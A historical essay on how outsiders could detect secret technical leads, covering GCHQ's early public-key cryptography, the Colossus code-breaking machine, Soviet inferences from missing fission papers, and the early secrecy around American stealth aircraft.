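The receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the number 5, the sender computes 5³ = 125 and divides by 33. The remainder, 26, is the encrypted message. The receiver, who knows that 33 is 3 × 11, works out (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and finds a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. That number is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. Raising 26 to the power of 7 gives 8,031,810,176, and dividing that by 33 leaves a remainder of 5, the original message.

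An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 26. To find the 7 in the same way, they need the 20, and to find the 20 they need the factors of 33. Anyone can factor 33, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product of two well-chosen primes of several hundred digits in a practical amount of time.

### Ellis, Cocks and Williamson

James Ellis joined CESG, GCHQ's communications security arm, in 1965. Like everyone else in the field, he assumed that two people could not communicate securely unless they already shared a secret. He changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone report from October 1944, which proposed that the person receiving a phone call should add noise to the line to drown out the speech for any eavesdropper. Having created the noise, the receiver could subtract it afterwards. The caller needed no secret, because the receiver took part in the encryption.

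Ellis wondered whether ordinary digital messages could work the same way. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, he says the question came to him in bed one night and the proof took a few minutes. He imagined three enormous tables, all of them public. The receiver picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result. The sender uses that result and the message to look up an entry in the second table, and sends back that entry. The receiver then uses the entry and the original number to look up the message in the third table. If the tables are sufficiently random, an eavesdropper can only search them entry by entry, which for a 100-bit message means about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts.

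Nobody could build such tables. In his January 1970 report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, Ellis set out the proof and stressed that it showed only that a system could exist. He had tried to find a practical one and had at times felt "tantalisingly near to success".

Ellis blamed his weak number theory and left the search to others. Clifford Cocks, who had just arrived from Cambridge, solved the problem in 1973. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes his method in little more than a page. It is RSA with the product of the primes also used as the exponent. In the example above, the sender would raise 5 to the power of 33 instead of 3, and the remainder happens to be 26 again. Cocks estimated that an eavesdropper's work would grow roughly with the fourth root of the product, which is around 10²⁵ steps for a 100-digit product. The legitimate users'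 work grows only with a small power of the number of digits.

Two months later, Williamson (1974) proposed a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*. The sender scrambles the message by raising it to a secret power, and the receiver scrambles the result again with a secret power of their own. The sender then undoes the first scrambling, and the receiver undoes the second. Each message travels between them three times, so the method is slow.

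Malcolm Williamson later found a simpler scheme, now called Diffie-Hellman, in which the two sides agree on a key instead of sending a message. Suppose both know the numbers 2 and 11. One side secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder of 2³ divided by 11, which is 8. The other picks 4 and sends the remainder of 2⁴, which is 5. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and again takes the remainder. Both 5³ and 8⁴ give 4, which becomes the shared key.

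### How far ahead GCHQ was

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working at Stanford without access to classified research, presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976 and a practical method that November. RSA followed in an MIT memo of April 1977.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In the open | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
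| RSA, or a close variant | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Security based on the difficulty of undoing exponentiation | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last figure is probably too low, since Ellis says Williamson wrote the scheme down long after thinking of it. The open researchers were first on two other ideas. Diffie and Hellman's November paper introduced digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message. Ellis's history mentions signatures only in the title of a paper it cites. GCHQ also had no counterpart to the knapsack scheme that Hellman and Ralph Merkle presented in 1977, although that scheme turned out to be weak.

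The lead shrank because open researchers moved faster. GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from the idea to a method like RSA, while open researchers took ten months. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the NSA's history centre, reports that Ellis judged in a classified paper of July 1976 that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their proposal work. They had a method within about a month, so Ellis had misjudged how long they would take even though he knew exactly what they still had to discover.

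These dates depend on papers that GCHQ itself released, more than two decades after the work they describe. CESG posted electronic versions but would not supply the originals, which Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called "thoroughly unsatisfactory" in *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999). In 2016, GCHQ published two of Ellis's 1970 papers (The Aperiodical, *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*). An NSA memo of 15 October 1976, which Bomgardner describes, is better evidence. In it, Andrew Arenth credited Williamson with a top secret paper of 1974, and GCHQ could not have planted this evidence in 1997 without the NSA's help.

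### What outsiders noticed before 1997

GCHQ's lead on the basic idea lasted six years and ended in June 1976. None of the clues with a known date is from before then, so outsiders seem to have had no sign of the lead while it lasted.

The first visible sign was official anger. Hellman later recalled that the NSA was "apoplectic" about the November 1976 paper, and the agency's director later warned publicly that unrestrained academic research could harm national security. This reaction had little bearing on who had the idea first. The NSA read foreign communications, and the spread of strong encryption threatened that work whether or not the agency already knew the method, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

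In the early 1980s, Diffie heard that Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, claimed the agency had discovered public-key methods before the academics and kept them secret. The claim came with no evidence, but Diffie investigated it. By September 1982, he had traced the idea to Ellis and persuaded him to meet at a pub in Cheltenham.

Ellis's classified memo about the evening survives, and Bomgardner retells it. NSA officials had warned Ellis that Diffie was "looking for snippets of information". Ellis at first denied even being a cryptographer. Diffie then asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, GCHQ's name for the technique. Ellis answered, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" He reported to his superiors that he had given away practically nothing.

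Diffie remembered it differently. In *British Document Outlines Early Encryption Discovery*, he told Wayner (1997) that within an hour of their meeting Ellis had said, "You did much more with this than we did." Ellis had a strong reason to leave such a remark out of his memo, and Diffie was recalling a conversation from years earlier. If Ellis did say it, he confirmed that GCHQ had the idea but had not done much with it.

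Diffie's question contained another clue, the term "non-secret encryption". Blaze (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, remarked on the day of the release that he had heard "spook-types" use it. People who learn a technique from published papers normally use its published name, so a different name among insiders suggests that they found the method separately. This may have been the best evidence available to anyone who had not met Ellis, though Blaze does not say that he drew this conclusion at the time.

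The separate name is another reason to doubt Shamir's argument from the titles of declassified NSA papers. In 1979, the NSA's technical journal published an article called "Public-Key Cryptosystems" by the mathematician Robert Kibler, so Shamir's list of titles must have stopped before then or left some out.

Some evidence was misleading. Gus Simmons, who worked on the control of nuclear weapons at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, said he had learned of public-key cryptography from a column in *Scientific American*. He saw at once how useful it would be in his field. An outsider who knew this could reasonably have concluded that no Western government had the technique, because Simmons was the sort of person a government would have told.

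Diffie came closest to detecting the lead. He correctly identified the agency, the man and the name of the technique fifteen years before the disclosure. But he did so by following up a boast from an official, Inman, and only after the lead was over. Inman had a motive to talk because others had published and were getting the credit. Nobody who knew the secret had that motive while it was still valuable.

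### Why there was so little to see

A deployed system would have needed manufacturers, trained operators and manuals, and any of these could have given outsiders a hint. GCHQ had only some papers and a few people who had read them. Campbell found that even the public-key email encryption product CESG was selling in 1999 did not derive from the work of the 1970s.

Ellis's 1970 report only partly supports the common view that a failure of imagination kept GCHQ from building public-key cryptography. Schneier wrote in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ's mathematicians "never understood its significance", and Diffie said much the same. But Ellis wrote in the report that setting keys remotely would be a "very profitable use" of such a system, and that is one of the main uses of public-key cryptography today. He closed by saying that the potential advantages were too obvious to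 need spelling out. He did not foresee signatures, or a public network on which strangers would need to trade with one another.

Doubts about cost and security also held the work back. Someone at GCHQ had calculated the speed and price of the equipment, and *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) was a "much-delayed response". Williamson had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove that his method was secure, though he admitted that nobody could prove this for ordinary ciphers either. He wanted help from someone who knew more number theory. Campbell points out that an academic in his position could have asked the best mathematicians in the world. Secrecy kept Williamson from consulting them, though they were the people most likely to resolve his doubts.

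Ellis had little influence inside the agency either. Richard Walton, a colleague, told Singh that Ellis was "a rather quirky worker" who did not really fit into CESG's daily business (*Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*).

### Whether an unused idea gave GCHQ a lead

GCHQ was several years ahead in its knowledge of public-key cryptography but not in working systems. Arguably the lead had no practical value, since it made no British message safer and the armed forces went on distributing keys by hand. Campbell goes further and counts the secrecy as a loss to the West. Designers of equipment for verifying arms control treaties adopted public-key methods as soon as they read about them, and by 1986 the United States had RSA inside monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The designers might have had these methods years earlier if GCHQ had told them.

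The opposing argument is that an agency that intercepts foreign communications benefits when others lack an idea, even if it never uses the idea itself. Ellis wrote that cryptography is worth most when its practitioners minimize "the information available to potential adversaries". NSA officials shared this view. Arenth assessed the damage from publication in a memo, and Kibler worried in 1979 that public-key products would further hamper analysts who were already struggling with better commercial encryption.

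The second argument is sound, but it describes the value of other people's ignorance, which would have been the same if GCHQ had never had the idea. The knowledge only gave GCHQ some warning of what others might build and the option to build something itself, which it did not take up. An outsider who learned of the papers in 1975 could have correctly concluded that GCHQ was years ahead, but its communications were no harder to read as a result.

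### The claim that the NSA was first

Some NSA veterans have dated the idea to well before Ellis. In Campbell's account, Inman dated the discovery to the early 1970s, but others remember him dating it to a decade before Diffie and Hellman. Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the NSA, said at a 1993 conference that a June 1962 presidential memorandum on locks for nuclear weapons in Europe had led the agency to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Bellovin (2004) notes that Simmons agreed with Frazer, minutes after saying that he himself had learned of the technique from a magazine. If Frazer was right, the NSA's lead on the idea may have been ten years or more, much longer than GCHQ's.

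Outsiders tested this claim more thoroughly than any of the other hints. Blaze telephoned the Kennedy Library, which started a declassification review and sent him a censored copy. By January 1994, a newsgroup was already discussing whether the document confirmed the rumour, and May (1994) forwarded the discussion to a mailing list that month. Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* presents the document as evidence that the NSA was first. Blaze's colleague Steven Bellovin was more careful. He told Wayner that nothing in it "would require public key cryptography", though he thought it might have led the agency to ask the right questions. For example, if someone fired a weapon, the government would want proof of who had given the order, which a digital signature can provide.

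The memo shows that the NSA had a reason to look for something, but not that it found public-key cryptography. A conventional cipher is enough to lock a weapon, and the first locks were mechanical, with five-digit combinations. Reinhold (1997) objected that the computers of 1962 were inadequate for public-key cryptography. That is evidence against a working device, but not against the NSA having had the idea, since Ellis's proof did not need a computer.

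Two other pieces of evidence seem to favour the NSA. The agency's STU-III secure telephone used public keys, and work on it may have begun in the mid-1970s, though the earliest published date is 1983. When the historian David Kahn asked the NSA to release its records, a staff member told him that "the guys who did this" were not willing to give interviews yet. But both would fit equally well if the NSA had learned the technique from GCHQ, with which it shared a great deal, and then worked on it further. So would the version of Inman's claim that refers to the early 1970s.

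Arenth's memo is much harder to reconcile with an American invention. He worked in the NSA's communications security organization, the part of the agency most likely to have known of one. Writing in October 1976 about how a secret had got out, he named Williamson as the originator of the method based on exponentiation. A few people elsewhere in the agency may have kept an earlier discovery from him, but the NSA has had little reason to hide such a discovery since 1997. When its history centre marked Diffie's induction into the agency's Hall of Honor in 2020, Bomgardner credited the secret invention to the three men at GCHQ and made no claim for the NSA.

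Frazer's account is therefore probably wrong, at least about the date. His memory may have merged early work on the weapons problem with British mathematics that arrived later. An NSA paper from before January 1970 that describes separate keys for encrypting and decrypting would prove him right, and the passages that censors removed from the advice attached to Kennedy's memo might too, but nobody has produced either.

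## Following people and gaps in the record: Colossus and the wartime silence on fission

Outsiders had little chance of noticing public-key cryptography at GCHQ because nobody there built anything. The long secrecy around Colossus, an electronic code-breaking machine of the Second World War, is harder to explain. Britain built about ten of the machines, with workshops, operators and maintenance engineers, yet outsiders took about thirty years to find out. Brian Randell, the Newcastle computer scientist who eventually did, started from a gap in one person's biography. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had noticed a gap in the scientific journals and concluded that other countries were secretly working on an atomic bomb.

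### What Colossus did

From 1941, the German high command encrypted many of its most important teleprinter messages with a cipher attachment made by Lorenz. A teleprinter represents each letter as five bits. As the attachment's twelve wheels turned, they produced a stream of letters, which the attachment combined with the message using XOR. A second attachment with its wheels in the same starting positions produced the same stream, which cancelled out the first and left the original message.

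The code-breakers at Bletchley Park, the forerunner of GCHQ, worked out the structure of this device without seeing one. They then had to find the starting positions of the wheels for each message. In November 1942, the mathematician William Tutte found a way to do this two wheels at a time. The first two had 41 and 31 positions, giving 1,271 combinations. For each combination, the code-breakers could compare a stream of bits from the wheels with a stream from the intercepted message and count how often the two agreed. The right combination usually agreed slightly more often than chance would predict. Testing every combination on a message of 5,000 letters takes more than six million comparisons, or over ten weeks at one per second without a break.

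Colossus did the counting. It read the message from a loop of punched paper tape at 5,000 characters a second and generated the wheel stream electronically. At that speed, trying all 1,271 combinations takes about 21 minutes. The improved Mark 2 worked on five characters at once, which cuts the time to about four minutes.

Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the Post Office, designed Colossus around about 1,500 valves (vacuum tubes), which can switch far faster than anything with moving parts. Many people doubted that this many valves could work reliably together. Flowers knew from his work on telephone equipment that valves mostly fail around the time someone switches them on, so he left them on. The first Colossus was running at Bletchley in December 1943. The first Mark 2 was working on 1 June 1944, five days before D-Day.

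### Two years ahead and 32 years secret

The natural comparison for Colossus is ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built to calculate the paths of shells. ENIAC was also secret during the war, but it became public in 1946, and for decades most people thought it was the first electronic computer. *The COLOSSUS* (Randell, 1980) gives details of both machines.

| | Colossus | ENIAC |
|---|---|---|
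| First in use | December 1943 | Late 1945 or early 1946 |
| Valves | About 1,500, and 2,400 in the Mark 2 | About 18,000 |
| Operations | Counting and logical comparison of bits | Arithmetic, including division and square roots |
| Setting up a new task | Plugboards and switches | Plugged cables, which could take a day or so |

Unlike modern computers, neither machine kept its program in memory, but both could make the next step depend on an earlier result. One of the code-breakers worked out how to make Colossus multiply, but it took so much plugging that it wasn't worth doing. Donald Michie, who had used Colossus straight after leaving school, thought it was not very far behind ENIAC on the way to a general-purpose computer.

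Britain had a large electronic machine working about two years before ENIAC, though it had no lead in electronic arithmetic. Its lead in knowledge was probably shorter than two years, because ENIAC's designers were already willing to risk building a machine with thousands of valves when their project began in May 1943, seven months before Colossus ran.

The secrecy lasted far longer than the lead. The British government made no official statement about Colossus until October 1975, 32 years after its invention. By 1949, researchers working in the open had practical computers that stored their own programs, which Colossus never did. For most of those 32 years, the government was concealing a machine that the rest of the world had overtaken, though it may also have been protecting the code-breaking methods. Measuring the lead from invention to disclosure overestimates it about sixteenfold. The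 same mistake may explain some of the 30-year leads that people attribute to the NSA.

### How Randell found it

Around 1971, Randell was collecting historical papers for a book on the origins of computers when a colleague asked why Alan Turing was not on his list. Randell (2012) recalls in *A Turing Enigma* that he had assumed Turing's work was either too theoretical or too late to include. In 1936, Turing had described an abstract machine that could carry out any calculation, and in 1945 he produced a detailed design for a real computer, the ACE. For the years between, the public record showed only that he had worked for the Foreign Office, which Randell had somehow learned meant code-breaking. Turing's mother wrote in her biography of him that nobody had ever given a hint of what he did.

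Randell began by trying, without success, to verify a claim by Lord Halsbury, who had run the government body that funded early British computers. Halsbury had written that a wartime meeting between Turing and the mathematician John von Neumann was decisive for the modern computer, but he could not remember where he had heard this. Turing's former colleagues and his mother could add little, and Randell nearly gave up. But he noticed that Turing had alluded in his 1945 design to long experience with electronic circuits, which nothing in Turing's known career explained.

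According to Computer Weekly's *One man's mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine*, Randell found an old newspaper review complaining that David Kahn's history of code-breaking had left out important wartime events in Britain. He also found that three people had already mentioned Colossus in print. Jack Good, a former Bletchley mathematician, gave the fullest account in a 1970 article in the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. His list of computers included a British one from 1943, which he described as "classified, electronic" and used for breaking codes. The article gave Randell the names of four people who had worked on the machine, along with its approximate size and a figure for its speed, though Good got Flowers's initials wrong and Michie later corrected the speed.

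Randell told the BBC in *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* that the veterans answered "in very guarded terms". He printed many of their replies in *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers* (1972). Flowers wrote that the machines were top secret and had never been declassified, then described them as digital and electronic, with wired programs. Michie wrote that they preceded ENIAC "by a matter of years", and that in 1970 he had asked for permission to release information and been refused.

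Randell then put the fragments together in a confidential draft and sent it to everyone he had quoted, partly to ask permission and partly to learn more. Michie replied with the name Colossus and the machines' designers, speeds, installation dates and number. People under an oath of secrecy may find it easier to add to an account than to start one, since they can see that others have already talked.

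The American computer scientist Donald Knuth sent a misleading reply to the draft. He had once had access to classified papers on early computers in code-breaking, and everything he found in them derived from ENIAC and its successor. An outsider would normally give great weight to someone who had seen the secret files, but Knuth's information seems to have concerned American developments, and Colossus was a British secret.

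Randell also wrote to the prime minister, Edward Heath, asking him to declassify the project. Heath refused because, in the words the BBC quotes, the "sensitive wartime operation" still had "important current implications", but he promised that the government would commission a detailed, classified history. (Randell dates the refusal to January 1972 but describes it after Michie's March letter naming the machine, so either the month or the order is probably wrong.) Heath's reply was for some time the only unclassified official document Randell knew of that in effect admitted that Britain had built a wartime computer. It was better evidence than most of the letters, because a government that had built no such machine would have had no history to commission.

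Randell published his findings in 1972, quoting people who he was sure had no right to say what they did. He then stopped. In 1974, the government relaxed its ban on discussing Bletchley's work, and a bestselling book on the subject followed. Randell tried again through Sir Leonard Hooper, a former head of GCHQ. In October 1975, the government released a few photographs and a page of explanation, and allowed him to interview the designers if he submitted his account for approval.

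Randell presented that account at a conference in Los Alamos in June 1976. John Mauchly, who had helped design ENIAC, was in the audience, and another participant saw his jaw drop. That evening Allen Coombs, who had taken over the project from Flowers, answered questions while Randell leaned over to remind him of the Official Secrets Act. Williams (2018) admits in *The First Public Discussion of the Secret Colossus Project* that he taped the session with a recorder hidden in his briefcase.

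| Date | What the public record contained | What was still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | A British group had a working electronic computer in 1943 | Who built it, where and why |
| 1968 | Max Newman's group at Bletchley worked on early electronic computers | The design and the exact purpose |
| 1970 | The machine broke codes, with a rough size and four names | What it was called and how many there were |
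| 1972 | The name, the designers, the speeds and the number built | Which cipher it attacked |
| 1975–76 | Official photographs and the designers' own accounts | The detailed logic, and officially the link to code-breaking |
| 1977 | A BBC series described its use on German teleprinter messages | The correct cipher machine, which the series misidentified |

Bletchley's own technical report on the attack, written in 1945, became public only in 2000.

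The official release was misleading on one point. Its caption credited Turing's earlier work with "its full influence on the design concept", but the people Randell interviewed said that Turing had no direct part in designing Colossus. The machine was mainly Flowers's work. Randell still found it by investigating Turing's missing years, because the people who had known Turing during the war were the right people to ask.

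### Why it took thirty years

Physical evidence was scarce because, according to the BBC, almost all the machines had been broken up and the design documents destroyed. Few people had ever known the whole story, since staff in one hut did not discuss their work with those in the next. Coombs and his colleague Bill Chandler could not remember anyone writing a maintenance manual.

The veterans also kept quiet when talking would have been natural. In September 1945, Flowers and Chandler visited the ENIAC team and met Mauchly and von Neumann. Flowers recognized a counting circuit he had needed to redesign for Colossus, but neither man could mention Colossus. A later history by Herman Goldstine, one of the ENIAC team, lists them among the early visitors only as "two others connected with the British Post Office Research Station".

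Several of these people then worked openly on computers. Newman, a pure mathematician, won a Royal Society grant in 1946 for a computing laboratory at Manchester, and took two Bletchley colleagues with him. Chandler and Coombs built a computer called MOSAIC. Turing designed the ACE, and an internal memorandum arguing for it promised the support of Sir Edward Travis "of the Foreign Office", who had run Bletchley Park. It is odd that a topologist, a logician and two telephone engineers from the same part of the Foreign Office all turned to computers within a year or so.

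But British computer projects were likely with or without a secret wartime machine, so their existence had a likelihood ratio not far above one. The plans for ENIAC's successor were circulating from 1945, and many engineers had learned fast electronics by working on radar, including the two who built Manchester's first computer. Halsbury called computers "the peace-time legacy of war-time radar". The people involved were better evidence, but only for someone who knew where they had all spent the war. Goldstine remarked on how surprisingly vigorous British computing was straight after the war, but did not connect it with a secret project.

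Even a lawsuit over the ENIAC patents did not uncover Colossus. The lawyers challenging the patents had good reason to look for earlier machines, and the case produced an enormous amount of testimony, but as far as Randell could determine, none of it mentioned Bletchley Park.

None of this explains the years after 1966, when the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in *Scientific American* that a British group had an electronic computer working in 1943. Any reader could have asked which group he meant. But McCarthy added that the word "computer" strictly meant a universal machine, which gave readers a reason to pass over the British one. Historians also thought they already knew what the first electronic computer was. Randell had an advantage because he was pursuing a specific question about Turing that could not be answered from the accepted history.

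### The fission papers that stopped

Scientists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, at the end of 1938. Fission releases neutrons that can split more nuclei, so physicists soon saw that a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, might be possible. At first they published freely. In his February 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, the Soviet physicist V. A. Maslov argued for military work on uranium and noted that most of the recent papers had appeared abroad.

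Flerov was well placed to notice when such papers stopped. In 1940, he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and published this in an American journal. The paper got no response. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books wrote on its blog that this silence was deliberate, because officials did not want to draw attention to secret work. That is possible, but plenty of good papers get no response, so the silence was weak evidence of secrecy by itself.

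After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, Flerov joined the air force and kept following the literature when he could. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that the once-regular foreign articles on uranium had disappeared. He concluded that the work had become secret and that its purpose was a bomb. In 1941 and 1942, he wrote to his former supervisor Igor Kurchatov, to the government's science representative Sergei Kaftanov and to Stalin. *Georgy Flerov*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes his warning to Stalin that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work.

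Flerov had therefore detected a lead before anyone disclosed it. In Pozen's terms, the missing papers turned a deep secret into a shallow one for any specialist who noticed their absence.

The letters' effect is less clear. Kaftanov recalled them as one of the essential reasons for the Soviet decision to begin a bomb programme, but he published his recollections in 1985. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter addressed to him, and the encyclopedia entry cites an article on distorted versions of the letters. The government also had better information. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American efforts shortly after the German invasion. By the time Stalin approved new work on uranium in September 1942, spies had been supplying direct evidence for about a year. Flerov's inference was correct, but the Soviet Union would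 probably have learned of the British and American work without it.

### What a silence can show

A short gap in publication can rule out chance. Suppose that American physicists had been publishing two papers a month on fission, independently of one another. The probability of seeing none for three months would be e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. But real papers are not independent, because a single cause can stop all of them at once, and several such causes have nothing to do with a secret programme:

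- Researchers may have moved to other work. An MIT project on electronic calculating circuits closed in 1942 because military projects elsewhere needed its staff.
- The field may look unpromising. In the Wilson Center's *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences* (1941), Soviet experts told military officials that practical use of fission energy was "a more or less distant prospect".
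- Journals may arrive late or not at all, especially for a reader serving near the front.
- Authors may withhold results to deny them to an enemy or a competitor, as AI laboratories now often do, without having made any breakthrough.

Soviet research shows that a silence can mislead. The war had interrupted uranium work there too, and Kurchatov had turned to other things. An American reading Soviet journals in early 1942 would presumably have seen fission papers disappear, but would have been wrong to infer a bomb programme. Flerov's inference was stronger because the United States had not been invaded and its laboratories were still open. A careful reader would also check whether the same journals were still printing other nuclear physics. If they were, late post or a general move to war work would be a much less likely explanation for the missing fission papers.

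Even a convincing silence shows only that work is probably under way, not how far it has got. American physicists began withholding fission papers in 1940, when they had little more than ideas. They achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. A reader of the journals would have seen the same absence of papers throughout. When Flerov wrote his letters, nobody had yet produced a chain reaction, but he could not have known that from the missing papers. A secret programme may also make little progress. In 1945, Flerov joined a Soviet mission to Germany that found the German project had not got very far.

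The Soviet government relied on spies to find out how far the Americans had got. In October 1944, Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of state security, reported continuing efforts to get more detailed information on uranium work abroad (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*; the translated title gets his first name wrong). In a letter to Beria, translated by the Wilson Center, Kurchatov referred to the "colossal development" of that work, the scale of which he could not have learned from the absence of fission papers in journals.

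### Whom an agency hires

Secret organizations have to recruit, and outsiders sometimes notice when a specialist joins one. In about 1975, for example, an algebraic geometer left a university for the NSA. His field includes elliptic curves, which academics did not propose using for cryptography until 1985. If the agency hired him to work on elliptic-curve cryptography, it may have been ten years ahead of academics.

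Leichter adds a detail that is at most weak support for this. A few years later, a former student met the man at a conference and asked how it felt not to publish openly. He replied that about 30 specialists in the world had once read and understood his papers, and that "there aren't quite as many now", but they really appreciated his work. Taken literally, this would mean that the agency had a sizeable group who could follow work this advanced. But he was joking, and the remark became public in 2008 through a friend of the person who heard it. It is also unclear from the remark whether he was still working on algebraic geometry.

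A single hire would be weak evidence even if the story were exact. Suppose that one pure mathematician in 20 is an algebraic geometer, and that an agency recruits 20 pure mathematicians a year without regard to their field. It would then have a 64% chance of hiring at least one algebraic geometer in any given year. Even if a secret elliptic-curve project made such a hire certain, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.6. Selection weakens the evidence further, because people retell this story now that elliptic curves have become important and forget the specialists hired from fields that did not.

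Bletchley's recruitment would have been equally hard to interpret. Its staff included mathematicians, chess champions and crossword experts. Tutte had been studying for a chemistry doctorate before he turned to mathematics. An outsider with a complete list of them might have guessed that they were breaking codes, but probably not that they were using a computer. The telephone engineers were a better clue, since an organization that borrows experts in electronic switching is probably building something.

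A cluster of hires from one narrow field would be more informative than a single case, particularly if the same people also stopped publishing. Knowing how many specialists the agency normally recruited would help an outsider tell whether the number was unusual. The skills people have when they leave may be even more useful. Turing went into the Foreign Office as a logician and came out with experience of electronic circuits, which he mentioned in a report that Randell was able to read in the early 1970s.

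## Following money, sites and sightings: stealth aircraft

Colossus worked indoors, and Britain broke up almost all the machines after the war. A military aircraft leaves more traces. A government has to pay for it, a factory has to build it, pilots have to test it in the open air, and an air force has to keep it somewhere for years. GCHQ needed none of this to have the idea of public-key cryptography. (Missile sites and AI data centres leave physical traces too.)

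In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States secretly developed stealth aircraft, which radar can detect only at short range. Outsiders followed the work through trade magazines, budget figures, crashes and sightings. The government has since released enough information to check most of their conclusions.

### Why shape matters more than coating

A radar station sends out pulses of radio waves and detects their echoes. An aircraft's radar cross-section measures the strength of its echo, given as the area in square metres of a standard reflector that would return the same echo. It depends on shape and materials as well as size, so a large aircraft can have a tiny cross-section.

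The pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance, and the echo spreads out in the same way on its return. The strength of the echo at the station is therefore proportional to σ/R⁴, where σ is the aircraft's radar cross-section and R is its distance. The station can detect only echoes above some minimum strength, so its detection range is proportional to the fourth root of σ.

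Suppose a radar station can detect an ordinary aircraft 200 km away. Making the aircraft's radar cross-section a thousand times smaller divides that range by the fourth root of 1,000, or about 5.6, which reduces it to about 36 km. An aircraft approaching at 900 km/h covers 200 km in more than 13 minutes but 36 km in less than two and a half, which may be too little time to aim and fire a missile.

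| Cross-section smaller by a factor of | Share of the detection range left | 200 km becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 112 km |
| 100 | 32% | 63 km |
| 1,000 | 18% | 36 km |
| 10,000 | 10% | 20 km |

Modest reductions in cross-section therefore achieve little. The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) estimated that coating existing Soviet aircraft with radar-absorbing material would make their cross-section about ten times smaller from the front, but radar could still detect them at more than half the original distance. According to Westwick's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021), American officials wanted to cut the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft by a factor of ten. Westwick notes that an aircraft physically 10,000 times smaller would be the size of a gnat, and the American goal required the same reduction in cross-section,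 shown in the last row of the table.

Reductions that large had to come mainly from the aircraft's shape. The aviation journalist Bill Sweetman explained in *What You Don't See Is What You Get* (1986) that conventional aircraft have large flat surfaces, such as the tail fin and the sides of the body, at right angles to most incoming radar waves. These surfaces reflect the waves straight back, as a mirror does with torchlight, while a tilted surface reflects them elsewhere. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* describes how the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, consists almost entirely of flat panels set at odd angles, while the later B-2 bomber gets the same effect from curves.

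### A Soviet theory and an American aircraft

Tilting the panels is not enough, because waves also scatter from the edges where panels meet, in directions that simple reflection does not predict. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, showed how to calculate this edge scattering in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962). The Soviet military did not classify the book, and the US Air Force translated it in 1971.

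Richelson (2013), who edited a collection of declassified stealth documents, writes that Lockheed radar specialist Denys Overholser took the theory to Ben Rich. Rich headed the Skunk Works, the company's secret aircraft division, and later called the theory "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology". Westwick gives Northrop, Lockheed's competitor, more of the credit for recognizing the theory's value. With the theory and enough computing power, engineers could calculate a shape's radar cross-section before building it.

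The Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the stealth programme in 1974. Lockheed won the contract for a small prototype, Have Blue, which first flew in December 1977. The full-sized F-117 first flew in June 1981 and entered service in October 1983. The government announced in August 1980 that it had stealth technology, but did not acknowledge the F-117 until November 1988. Northrop, which had won the B-2 contract in 1981, showed that aircraft to the press later that month.

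### Before the secrecy

Outsiders could see the most at the start, when much of the research behind stealth was unclassified and the programme itself was at the lowest level of secrecy. Westwick writes that the Pentagon moved it to the highest level in 1976 (a congressional inquiry gave the year as 1977), and that by then American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*, which people in the industry called "Aviation Leak", had already revealed the programme to the Soviets.

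In August 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Stealth' plane* recalled that the trade newsletter *Aerospace Daily* had described a one-man, 12,000-pound "Stealth" aircraft on 23 July 1976, while it was under construction at Lockheed's plant in Burbank, California. According to the report, DARPA was sponsoring the $90 million programme, which aimed to make aircraft harder to detect by eye, ear and radar. The report was right about the plant, the sponsor and the single seat, and the aircraft, Have Blue, weighed at most about 12,500 pounds.

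The newsletter was less reliable about who was in charge. It credited Kelly Johnson, the most famous American aircraft designer, who had retired as head of the Skunk Works. Westwick describes Johnson as an obstacle who insisted that aerodynamics should determine an aircraft's shape and had held back earlier stealth work at the company. Outsiders who took his name as a sign that the project was serious reached the right conclusion from poor evidence.

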